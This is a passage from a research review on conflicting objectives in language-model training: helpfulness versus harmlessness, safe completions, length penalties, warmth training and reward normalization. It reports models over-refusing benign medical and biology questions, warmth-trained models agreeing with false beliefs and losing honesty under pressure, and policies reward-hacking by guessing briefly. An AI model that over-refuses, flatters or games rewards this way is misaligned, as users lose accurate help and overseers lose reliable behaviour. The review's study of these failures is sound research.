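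Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes reward models more robust to misleading answers, and that joint training loses some of that robustness. But the harmlessness-only models also scored the worse response higher on 82% of the easy instructions. A model that gave lower scores to answers that look helpful would do badly on the easy instructions and well on the LLMBar task. If that is what happened, joint training didn't lose much of value on LLMBar.

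The pair then looked for the cause inside the networks. For each goal, they selected the 10% of neurons (internal units) with the highest average activation on that goal's data. Setting the harmlessness neurons to zero in the harmlessness-only models lowered accuracy by 12 points on harmlessness tasks and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. Setting the helpfulness neurons to zero in the helpfulness-only models lowered accuracy by 7 points on helpfulness tasks and raised it by about 5 on harmlessness tasks. They conclude that neurons for one goal suppress the other.

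A simpler explanation is that removing important neurons makes a reward model's choices more random. Without its harmlessness neurons, the harmlessness-only model's accuracy fell from 98.7% to 71.2% on refusing harmful requests and rose from 5.8% to 32.8% on answering innocent ones. Both moved toward 50%, as did the results on nearly all two-option tasks. The reward scores also shrank toward zero.

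About half of the neurons selected for either goal were selected for both, compared with 30% for random neurons drawn from the same layers. Some overlap is likely even without a link to the goals, because both reward models started from the same pretrained network and may have kept its most active neurons.

In the mixed models, removing the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Removing the neurons specific to one goal never lowered it by more than 1.2 points. An overlap of one half makes the shared group about twice as large as either of the others, but that difference is too small to explain the result. The shared neurons clearly matter, but they could serve both goals in the same way.

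To find out, Tanwar and Atanasova replaced the shared neurons' activations in the mixed model with those from each single-goal model. They counted +1 if both replacements moved a task's accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. The average was −0.50 on harmlessness tasks, which is their best evidence that the goals compete for the same neurons, but only −0.04 on helpfulness tasks. The measure is also noisy. On harmlessness tasks, it gave +0.375 for one set of random neurons and 0.00 for another.

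### Small models or mixed labels?

The next table gives each reward model's accuracy on new comparisons from the part of HH-RLHF it was trained on.

| Model | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 69.2% | 70.3% | 64.9% |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.3% | 72.0% | 68.2% |
| GPT-2 large | 69.1% | 72.1% | 64.7% |
| SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | 70.3% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
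| SmolLM2, 360 million parameters | 72.8% | 72.3% | 68.5% |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion parameters | 74.5% | 73.8% | 73.2% |

In the SmolLM2 family, the gap between the mixed model and the average of the single-goal models shrank from 6 points to 4 and then to 1 as the models grew. GPT-2 showed no such trend, though its largest mixed model varied the most between runs. The SmolLM2 results fit what Bai and colleagues found with models up to 30 times larger. These findings don't justify assuming that large reward models have the same interference, or that the averages of 0.57 and 0.62 are properties of the two goals.

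Contradictory labels can't explain much of the gap. If similar comparisons had opposite labels in the two parts of HH-RLHF, models of every size would lose accuracy, but the largest SmolLM2 lost only about a point, compared with 6 for the smallest. Small models may be worse at recognizing which kind of request they are given.

The data probably explain why the single-goal models were so extreme. The harmlessness data seldom show a case where a full answer is right, so the rule "prefer the refusal" fits them well. A reward model that learns this rule will also prefer refusals of innocent questions. Training the same models on data like those of Dai and colleagues, with both helpfulness and harmlessness labels on every pair, would test this explanation.

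### Can more samples find a better answer?

If a policy rarely produces answers that are both safe and helpful, a developer can sample more responses and train on the best ones. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026), Huang, Lin and colleagues sampled 16, 32 and 64 responses to each prompt from a Llama-3 model. A language model rated their helpfulness from 1 to 5, and a classifier labeled them safe or unsafe.

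On ordinary prompts, the share of responses rated 4 or 5 changed by less than two percentage points as the number of samples grew. On safety prompts, more than 30% of responses got the lowest helpfulness rating, and the best ratings did not improve either. Huang and colleagues conclude that the prompt limits the rewards a response can reach.

The stable shares don't support this conclusion, because drawing more responses from the same policy shouldn't change how common each rating is. It should only make rare responses more likely to appear. If 2% of a policy's responses to a prompt were both safe and very helpful, at least one would appear in 16 samples 28% of the time and in 64 samples 73% of the time. The lack of better ratings is more relevant, but it could equally mean that this model hardly ever writes such answers.

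They then trained the model with DPO, using the safe response with the highest reward score as the preferred response in each pair. In the table, the harmless rate again comes from AdvBench's harmful requests, and the win rate from AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions.

| Training | Harmless rate | Helpful win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Helpfulness only | 30.0% | 68.3% |
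| Safety only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| One after the other, 16 samples | 99.8% | 39.6% |
| One after the other, 64 samples | 97.5% | 46.4% |
| Both together, 16 samples | 99.5% | 54.4% |
| Both together, 64 samples | 99.4% | 54.3% |

Joint training improved both scores over the starting model, but helpfulness stayed well below the 68.3% that helpfulness training had reached, and more samples didn't help. The test prompts don't force this loss, because a model could score perfectly on both benchmarks by refusing every request in AdvBench and answering every instruction in AlpacaEval well. The loss must therefore come from the model or its training.

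Huang and colleagues got past this limit by changing the training prompts. Their method, MORA, finds prompts on which the model's responses have low average helpfulness and has a language model merge each one with a different kind of request. For example, it might combine a question about poisons with one about storing cleaning products. The policy answers several versions of the merged prompt. MORA keeps the version with the largest gap in helpfulness between the best response that meets the safety requirement and the worst one that fails it, then trains on that pair. Because the preferred response must meet the safety requirement, extra helpfulness can't make up for a lack of safety.

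The team replaced the pure safety data with 5,856 of these merged examples. With UltraFeedback as the helpfulness data, MORA reached a harmless rate of 96.5% and a win rate of 79.1%. The method with the next best average reached 94.0% and 70.1%. All the methods were tested on the same requests, so this is good evidence that the others had not reached the front. The competing methods used responses from earlier studies, so part of the gain may come from sampling new ones, as in the work on reward-consistent data.

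*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, and did not find a way to avoid it. Across all the training runs, changes in safety and helpfulness fell close to a downward-sloping line (R² = 0.77). But the training data included responses from models that were both safe and helpful, such as GPT-5.1, so better behavior was possible for some models. The paper leaves open whether the training method, the amount of data or the goals themselves kept the trained models from learning it.

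### Rewarding the most helpful safe answer

Developers have often trained models to choose between full compliance and refusal, depending on what the user seems to intend. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI replaced this approach when it trained GPT-5. As an example of the old approach's flaws, they report that OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave full technical details for igniting a pyrotechnic mixture when the question read like an engineering problem, but refused when a more suspicious wording asked for the same facts.

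The new reward for a response is

reward = helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. If we divide the scores in the dog example by ten, the full page of advice gets 0.81, the flat refusal 0.09 and the sedative instructions 0.07. A refusal is thus hardly better than a harmful answer, and both are far worse than safe advice. The product isn't a strict limit, however. A response that scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety gets the same reward as a fully safe one that scores 0.6 for helpfulness.

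OpenAI also changed what counts as helpful. A response can score high on helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by supporting the user's goals in another way, such as explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives. A model can therefore score well on both rewards even when a direct answer would be dangerous. Before this stage, supervised training taught the model three kinds of reply: a direct answer, general guidance without operational details, and a refusal that points the user to something else.

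Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one with refusal training and one with safe completions, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use requests, which could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes, and about as safe on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. Among safe responses, its helpfulness, rated from 1 to 4, was slightly higher on benign and dual-use requests and more than a full point higher on malicious ones.

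The large gain on malicious requests comes partly from the scoring scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 and a refusal with safety information 2. The averages also include only safe responses, so the two models are averaged over different sets of responses.

In a better test, human reviewers compared the two models on prompts about illicit behavior without seeing OpenAI's safety policy, and rated every response for safety. They considered 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%, with the rest tied. On these prompts, at least, the refusal-trained model was less helpful without being any safer. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the product, the broader definition of helpfulness or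 the supervised training.

On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful and equally safe. GPT-5 also did better than o3, but those models differ in many other ways. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers to these prompts, 15% were of moderate or high severity, compared with 43% of o3's.

### What remains on dual-use requests

Safe completions still leave many failures. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on benign, dual-use and malicious versions of 115 tasks. Safe responses were scored by their helpfulness, and unsafe ones got zero. GPT-5.4 had the highest average, 0.56 out of 1. Malicious requests lower this figure because they often allow little safe help, but even on dual-use requests the average across models was only 0.48.

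Most of the loss in score on dual-use requests came from unsafe answers. When a model answered both the benign and the dual-use version of a task safely, its score was only 0.04 lower on the dual-use version. This suggests that caution doesn't have to lower the score much, although the tasks a model handled safely both times may have been easier.

The kind of caution also mattered. General answers that stayed on the risky topic were unsafe 58% of the time, slightly more often than direct answers (52%). Answers that turned the request into a safer task and then gave concrete help were unsafe only 19% of the time. An AI judge rated the answers, and on dual-use requests its severity scores were further from the human average than a single person's were.

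Some of the failures came from the policy's training. Uppaal and colleagues took the dual-use requests that a model had answered unsafely and asked the same model how it ought to respond to them. GPT-5.4 often chose a limited answer or a refusal, so it could identify the risk but hadn't acted on it. Safety also depended on wording. When the team paraphrased the requests, the models gave safe answers to every version of a request only 53% of the time.

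Other safeguards block requests that carry little risk. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that Anthropic's model refused questions from standard medical exams and questions about ordinary cases of inherited metabolic disease, but couldn't determine whether Anthropic's filter for dangerous biology was responsible. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) found that refusals of biology tasks depended on the words in the request, so a routine task with a flagged keyword could be blocked while a hazard hidden in a protein file was missed. A better filter could reduce both kinds of error at once.

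But no filter or reward can remove the conflict from every request. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a summary of the work for general readers, gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user might be preparing for a holiday or building explosives, and the same number would help in both cases. Offering safety advice instead may earn a high score for indirect helpfulness, but a user planning a display still wouldn't have the number.

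Suppose 1,000 people send the same request and one of them intends harm. If a full answer gives each of the other 999 one unit of benefit, it does more good than harm only if the one person causes less than 999 units of harm. The developer has to estimate that harm and decide how much risk to accept. *BioSecBench-Refusal* calls the acceptable level of risk "a sliding scale set by human values and governance norms".

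Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, reach a similar conclusion with game theory. In their model, an AI gives public advice that both a defender and an attacker can use. They prove that public advice that helps the defender involves a fundamental trade-off. If a developer could instead verify who was asking, it could give the full answer to the defender alone, and a more detailed answer would no longer have to help the attacker.

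## Do concision and a warm tone cost accuracy?

Researchers have measured losses of accuracy after training models for concision or for warmth, even though a correct answer can also be short or kind. These conflicts seem different from the one that arises when a user asks for a stranger's home address, where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict because of the request itself.

### Length penalties on easy and hard problems

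Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and it often runs to thousands of tokens (word fragments). To save computation, developers train them to write less, usually by subtracting a length penalty from the reward for a correct answer.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, set a target of B tokens for the average response and trained on

reward = correctness − λ × max(0, (length − B)/B)

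where correctness is 0 or 1. λ rises when the average response in a batch is longer than B and falls toward zero when it is shorter. A response under B tokens gains nothing by shrinking further.

They trained DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small mathematics model, with B = 2,000. The table compares the result with GRPO on correctness alone. MATH is a large set of competition problems, and AIME 2024 is a set of 30 much harder ones.

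| Training | MATH accuracy | MATH tokens | AIME accuracy | AIME tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 85.9% | 3,019 | 38.8% | 8,140 |
| Correctness only | 85.3% | 1,767 | 29.6% | 6,122 |
| LACONIC | 85.6% | 1,556 | 34.8% | 3,976 |

LACONIC cut the tokens by about half on both MATH and AIME. Accuracy fell by 0.3 points on MATH and by 4 points on AIME, where 4 points is about one problem in 30. With a second model and a target of 1,500 tokens, accuracy fell by 1.0 point on MATH and 5.8 points on AIME.

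The length penalty may not have caused the loss on AIME, since training on correctness alone also lowered the AIME score by nine points. LACONIC's training cut off responses at about 4,000 tokens. If the same limit applied to the run on correctness alone, long solutions to hard problems received no reward, which would discourage long responses even without a length penalty.

Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, penalized only part of each response. In one version of their method, correct responses get a higher advantage on "core" tokens, those in passages where the model is unusually confident. Once the response exceeds a length limit, the other tokens get a lower advantage, reduced in proportion to (length − limit)/length.

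This method shortened an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's responses on MATH-500 from 4,412 tokens to 1,462 and raised its accuracy from 89.2% to 94.2%. On AIME 2025, the model's responses went from 7,737 tokens to 3,276, and it still solved 10 of the 30 problems. A 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model lost only about a point on MATH-500 but went from solving five AIME problems to two. The tests cut off responses at 8,192 tokens, so the original models probably ran out of room on many AIME problems. Some of the benefit of shorter reasoning may be that the model reaches an answer before the cutoff.

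### Where the loss begins

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports enough results on one 1.5-billion-parameter model to trace how accuracy changes with length. Training rewarded both correct answers and individual reasoning steps. One run had no length penalty, and three each used a different version of the penalty.

| Length penalty | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
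|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% at 2,594 tokens | 32.5% at 8,027 | 24.4% at 7,602 |
| Uniform | 86.4% at 2,064 | 32.9% at 6,568 | 25.4% at 6,163 |
| Adaptive | 86.5% at 1,597 | 34.0% at 4,915 | 23.3% at 4,627 |
| Static | 83.7% at 1,276 | 25.2% at 3,264 | 20.6% at 2,702 |

On AIME 2024, accuracy is nearly flat from 8,027 tokens down to 4,915, then drops by almost nine points by 3,264. On MATH-500, the curve stays flat down to about 1,600 tokens. Concision and accuracy are therefore close to independent in the flat range and conflict below it, and the conflict starts at a greater length on harder problems. (The differences on AIME 2025 are too small to locate the bend.)

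The flat range exists because much of the text is padding. Zeng and colleagues looked at where "Wait" appeared in one model's reasoning. An early "Wait" led the model to detect its misreading of the problem, while a late one reopened a step it had already confirmed and added about 700 tokens.

Suppose half the problems on a test need 1,000 tokens of working and half need 4,000, and a model writes 6,000 on each. Cutting every response to 4,000 tokens doesn't lower accuracy if the cut removes only padding. At 3,000 tokens, the model fails the hard half but still solves the rest. Real problems vary more, so average accuracy falls gradually as responses get shorter. Lu and Jiang's MATH-500 runs, in which responses shrank to about 100 tokens, probably ended well below the length at which accuracy starts to fall.

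Training for shorter responses can also reduce accuracy more than the shorter length requires. In the same stepwise study, training with a length penalty on whole responses and a reward only for correct answers gave 79.5% accuracy on MATH-500 at 1,534 tokens. The adaptive penalty gave 86.5% at nearly the same length. Most of that seven-point difference was avoidable, though the step rewards probably account for part of it.

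### Why a fixed penalty cuts too much

*Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) uses a short derivation to show where a fixed penalty stops. If training maximizes accuracy(L) − λL, where L is the length, the best length satisfies

d accuracy/dL = λ

At the length where accuracy peaks, this slope is zero, so with any positive λ the reward is highest at a shorter length, where accuracy is lower. The loss is small if the curve is nearly flat around the peak. LACONIC can avoid the loss when the budget is large enough, because λ can then fall to zero.

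A fixed per-token penalty can be especially harmful on hard problems, as *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) points out. Suppose the reward is correctness minus 0.0001 per token. A correct solution of 12,000 tokens scores −0.2, while a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens scores −0.1, so training favors giving up early. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) weakens the penalty on correct responses when few of the model's attempts at a problem succeed, and keeps it close to full strength when most do.

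### When longer reasoning is worse

Accuracy can also fall as responses get longer. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three models with length penalties of different strengths. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base was more accurate with a penalty (24.7%, at about 6,600 tokens per response) than without one (19.5%, at over 12,000 tokens). But on AIME 2025, which was harder, the same model's accuracy rose with length over the whole range they tested, from 13.3% to 21.5%.

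They also sampled many answers to each problem. As responses got longer, the most common answer was right more often, but individual answers also strayed from it more often. Longer reasoning might therefore help a system that takes a majority vote even when it doesn't help one that uses a single answer. Cut-off responses didn't cause the decline in single-answer accuracy, at least for the model they retested with twice the length limit.

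*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) tests for conflict on each question during training. It sorts the sampled responses by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter and longer halves. The reward on that question favors longer responses if the longer half is more accurate, and shorter responses if the shorter half is.

This test is noisy with few responses. Suppose a model writes eight responses to a question and each has a 50% chance of being right, whatever its length. The shorter and longer halves will still differ in accuracy 73% of the time. A real difference can mislead too, because a model may write more when it is stuck. Its long responses would then be less accurate, but shortening them wouldn't make them more accurate.

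The choice of test problems can also hide a conflict. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) trained models on mathematics with different length limits. Raising the limit above 256 tokens did not clearly improve accuracy on familiar kinds of problem, but accuracy on unfamiliar kinds kept rising with the training limit, even when every model could use 4,096 tokens in the test. A developer who tested only familiar problems would have concluded that shorter reasoning did not reduce accuracy.

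### Training models to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, to imitate replies rewritten in a warmer style. GPT-4o rewrote the replies, which came from 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. According to the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the researchers told GPT-4o to express empathy, reassure users and validate their feelings without changing any facts. This was supervised training with no reward, so reinforcement learning might have different effects.

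The team tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. They also added statements to the questions, such as an expression of sadness or a false belief. In one example, a user who feels down says the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

| What the user's message contained | Average increase in error rate after warmth training |
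|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 points |
| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| A false belief | 11.0 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style: direct, concise and unemotional. Error rates changed by anywhere from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect of warmth from 7.4 points to 7.0. Scores for broad knowledge and school mathematics barely changed, except that Llama-3.1-8B lost 8.6 points on broad knowledge.

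### A control with no change of tone

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) repeated the training with a larger set of 15,870 conversations and three models with 8 billion parameters. They added a control trained on the original, unrewritten replies. The table averages the results for the three models. An AI judge rated replies to counseling questions from 1 to 5 for empathy.

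| Training | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | TriviaQA (general knowledge) | MedQA (medicine) | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 56% | 64% | 3.66 |
| Original replies | 69% | 49% | 59% | 3.16 |
| Warm replies | 71% | 50% | 59% | 4.26 |

Training on the original replies lowered accuracy about as much as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the loss came from the mismatch between casual conversations and the test questions.

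This seems to contradict the cold control, but Ibrahim and colleagues ran that control only on models with at least 32 billion parameters, which may withstand this kind of training better than smaller models. Llama-3.1-8B was in both studies but had no cold control, and its loss of broad knowledge suggests that the training damaged it more generally.

The new control also differs from the warm replies in more than tone. Its replies came from ChatGPT in 2023 or earlier, while GPT-4o rewrote the warm ones and may have improved them in other ways. Those improvements could hide a loss of accuracy caused by warmth. A neutral rewrite by GPT-4o would have been a better comparison.

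These results also don't settle whether warm models agree with false beliefs more often. Shi and colleagues tested sycophancy with multiple-choice questions about opinions. The original models already took the user's side 94% to 96% of the time, so training could hardly increase the rate.

### Can a model be warmer without losing accuracy?

Shi and colleagues also varied the instructions given to models without training them. A minimal prompt asked for direct answers with no emotional language. An "accuracy first" prompt allowed warmth where appropriate, provided it never made answers less correct. An "extreme" prompt made emotional connection the highest priority.

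| Model and prompt | Empathy | TruthfulQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, minimal | 3.47 | 74.3% | 55.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy first | 3.78 | 79.9% | 58.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, extreme | 4.69 | 67.7% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, minimal | 3.67 | 82.0% | 75.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, accuracy first | 3.79 | 85.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, extreme | 4.73 | 81.1% | 74.4% |

Both models became slightly warmer and more accurate with the accuracy-first prompt, so the minimal prompt had left them below the front for these scores. As with concision, a loss appeared only toward the end of the range, and it was clear for Llama but only about a point for GPT-4o-mini. But the empathy scores come from counseling questions and the accuracy scores from factual ones. A model could do well on both by being warm on the counseling questions and plain on the factual ones, so these averages can't show whether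 the two goals conflict within a single reply.

Better-matched training data removed most of the loss on factual questions. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o write warm replies to 4,803 prompts, many of them similar to the test questions. Training on these replies lowered average accuracy on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA by less than a point.

Honesty scores still fell on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts its own beliefs, for example by writing an article that claims the moon landing was a hoax. The three models lost 23, 9 and 13 points. When they were instead trained on GPT-4o's answers to the same prompts in a tone suited to each topic, such as firm for corrections and warm for emotional support, two models lost 8 and 6 points and the third gained 20. However, the tone-matched answers didn't make the models as warm. Uniformly warm training scored highest in 17 of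 18 comparisons across three models and six measures of empathy.

They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, using an empathy reward. The reward combined an empathy score from a separate 9-billion-parameter model with terms for response quality and length. Empathy on the counseling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92. TruthfulQA didn't change and MedQA rose by two points, but TriviaQA and the honesty score each fell by about six. This was a single run, with no control model trained on the same prompts with a different reward. TriviaQA also requires an exact match, so a correct answer in different words can count as an error.

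*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports another partial success. The training made every tested model warmer and also improved safety, but scores for broad knowledge fell modestly.

### What could explain the loss?

A reply to a factual question can be both very warm and fully accurate. For example, it can sympathize with a user who feels down and still explain that the Earth is round. One such reply is enough to show that warmth and accuracy don't inherently conflict on factual questions, though a particular model may still be unable to combine them reliably.

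The loss of accuracy could instead be a side effect of the training examples. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in human conversation, so a model that learns to sound warm may also learn to avoid contradicting people. The rewritten replies might also have softened some corrections. The team told GPT-4o to preserve the facts but compared only 50 rewritten messages with the originals.

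A third possibility is that the reward measures the wrong thing. If raters or a reward model treat agreement as warmth, adding a warmth score to reinforcement learning will favor replies that confirm false beliefs. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that people's impressions of empathy and sycophancy overlap. A flawed reward can't explain the losses from supervised training, though, because that training used no reward.

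Automatic measures can also confuse warmth with sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) gives examples of kind replies that an existing scorer marked as sycophantic although they disagreed with the user. One reply told a recruiter that they probably meant no harm but had done real damage by promising someone a job. Ibrahim and colleagues used a warmth score that measures whether a text seems more likely to come from a friend than from a stranger. Shi and colleagues found that this score matched people's judgments about which of two replies was more empathetic only 31% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-4o as a judge. However, Ibrahim and colleagues did confirm with human raters that their trained models seemed warmer.

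To separate these explanations, researchers could write four replies to each question: warm and correct, warm and wrong, neutral and correct, and neutral and wrong. *FIGS* used part of this design, with 50 pairs of replies that had the same warm opening and reasoning but different conclusions. The questions should include false beliefs and expressions of sadness, and people should check the facts in every reply and rate its warmth.

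A developer could then score the replies with the warmth reward. If the wrong reply scores higher than a correct one that people find equally warm, the reward is favoring agreement. To test the training examples, the developer would have the same writer produce warm and neutral versions of the correct replies, then train some copies of one model on the warm versions and others on the neutral ones, using several seeds and keeping the KL divergence similar. If the warm copies are just as accurate, the training examples probably caused the earlier losses in accuracy.

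If the warm copies are still less accurate, the next step is to train with separate rewards for accuracy and warmth at several weights, using a warmth reward that passed the first test. A loss of accuracy that persists across training methods within the same KL budget would be good evidence of a real limit for that model. Repeating the test on a larger model would show whether the limit depends on the model's ability.

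## What goes wrong when conflicting rewards are treated as independent?

Developers who haven't measured how their rewards interact often weight them equally and expect each to influence training equally. They're right if the rewards are uncorrelated and their scores vary by the same amount, but they can be badly wrong otherwise.

### How much of the training does each reward get?

By the covariance law, a small training step raises the combined score s by about η × Var(s). The share of this rise that comes from reward i is

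share = w_i × Cov(r_i, s) / Var(s)

The shares add up to 100%, but some can be negative. In the dog example, the four rewards have equal weight, yet the shares are 59% for harmlessness, 34% for tone, 28% for helpfulness and −21% for concision. Harmlessness has the largest share partly because its scores vary the most.

Correlations make the rewards' shares of the signal unequal even when all the rewards vary equally. Suppose four rewards each have a variance of 1 and a weight of 1. Helpfulness, correctness and completeness correlate at 0.9 with one another, and concision is uncorrelated with all three. Helpfulness, correctness and completeness each have a covariance of 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.8 with the total, while concision has a covariance of 1. The total has a variance of 3 × 2.8 + 1 = 9.4, so concision accounts for 1/9.4, or about 11%, of the signal instead of 25%. It would need a weight of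 about 1.7 to reach 25%.

Negative correlations can reduce a reward's share to zero. If concision correlates at −0.5 with each of two other rewards, its covariance with the total is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The first step then doesn't improve concision, even though concision has a third of the weight.

A developer can therefore stop concision from improving without changing its weight. When helpfulness is the only other reward, concision has a covariance of 0.5 with the total reward, so it improves. Adding a near copy of helpfulness reduces the covariance to zero, and adding another makes it negative.

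The more rewards there are, the weaker the conflict needs to be. With k other rewards of equal weight and spread, a reward starts to fall if its average correlation with them is below −1/k. For nine others, that is −0.11, which takes several hundred responses to detect reliably. (These shares describe only the next step, and they change as the policy does.)

### Normalizing each reward separately

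*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that GRPO can give different combinations of rewards the same advantages because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose there are two yes-or-no rewards and two rollouts per prompt. The rollouts' total rewards are 0 and 1 on one prompt, and 0 and 2 on another. The standard deviations are 0.71 and 1.41, so both pairs get advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. Training therefore reinforces a rollout that earned both rewards only as strongly as one that earned a single reward.

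GDPO instead normalizes each reward within the group and then adds the results. The better rollout now gets an advantage of 0.71 on the first prompt and 1.41 on the second. Finally, GDPO normalizes these totals across the batch so that advantages don't grow with the number of rewards.

In a test of tool calling with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy over five runs and produced the correct format 80.7% of the time, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation would also distinguish the two prompts above, but models trained that way reached 29.3% accuracy and never produced the correct format.

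Liu and colleagues also trained three models on mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows the results on AIME problems.

| Model | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Over 4,000 tokens, GRPO | Over 4,000 tokens, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
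| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both accuracy and length for every model, so GRPO had not reached the Pareto front. But all three models were still less accurate on AIME after training than before. With either method, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered more under GDPO than under GRPO.

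The tool-calling experiments in *GD2PO* give more mixed support. With three rewards, GDPO was 7.6, 0.1 and 3.8 percentage points more accurate than GRPO on three models. With two rewards, GDPO ranged from 1.6 points less accurate than GRPO to 0.3 points more accurate.

### Why the conflict remains

GDPO gives every reward the same spread within a group but doesn't change how the rewards correlate. The example with four rewards already assumed equal spreads, so concision would still get only about 11% of the signal.

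In an example from Liu and colleagues, three rollouts score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. Each rollout's total is 1, so GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages. The advantages for each reward are non-zero, at (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), but with equal weights they cancel exactly when GDPO adds them.

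*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) describes GDPO's normalization as a form of implicit reward weighting that is still open to interference. These weights can be surprising. Suppose that 8 of 16 rollouts are correct and 15 have the right format, and that the two rewards are nearly uncorrelated. Format gets about 19% of the signal in a plain sum, because it hardly varies, but about half after separate normalization. The one rollout with the wrong format gets an advantage of −3.75 for format, so training discourages it even if its answer is correct.

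Adding up the advantages can also hide a serious failure. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which is about training AI agents for caregiving, notes that under GDPO a response that violates a safety rule can still have a positive total advantage. For example, an advantage of −1.5 for safety and +0.5 for each of four other rewards adds up to +0.5.

Conflict can also make training noisier. When two rewards are negatively correlated, their total varies little, and dividing by its standard deviation magnifies any errors in the scores. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) gives this as a reason to use GDPO. For two rewards with a variance of 1, the total has a standard deviation of 1.41 if they are uncorrelated but only 0.45 if they correlate at −0.9, so the same scoring error changes the advantage about three times as much in the second case.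 GDPO avoids this within each group, but its last step divides by the standard deviation of the totals across the batch, which is also small if the rewards conflict on most prompts.

### When one reward is easier to earn

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo et al., 2026) analyzes what happens when a policy can earn one reward more reliably than another. In one example, if we read the rewards as correctness and brevity, the policy has two main options: guess or work the problem out. Guesses are always brief, but only 10% are correct. Worked-out answers are correct 91% of the time and brief 10% of the time. Guessing earns an average total reward of 1.10, while working the problem out earns 1.01.

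Li and colleagues prove that GRPO's average update leads to guessing, whatever the starting policy. Training thus lowers correctness by 81 percentage points to raise the total reward by 0.09. The same holds for any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for earning either one.

In this model, a developer can prevent the collapse by giving correctness at least 1.12 times the weight of brevity. But the weight needed depends on how often longer answers are right. Here they are right 90% of the time. If they were right 20% of the time, correctness would need more than five times the weight of brevity. This may be why Li and colleagues found that a weight safe for one size of model failed for another.

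The theorem assumes that no option is reliably both correct and brief, but real models often have such an option. Li and colleagues asked a small Qwen model for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21. After training on correctness alone, the model correctly answered 4 in 205 tokens. After training on the sum of a correctness reward and a reward for using fewer than 200 tokens, it incorrectly answered 1 in 8 tokens.

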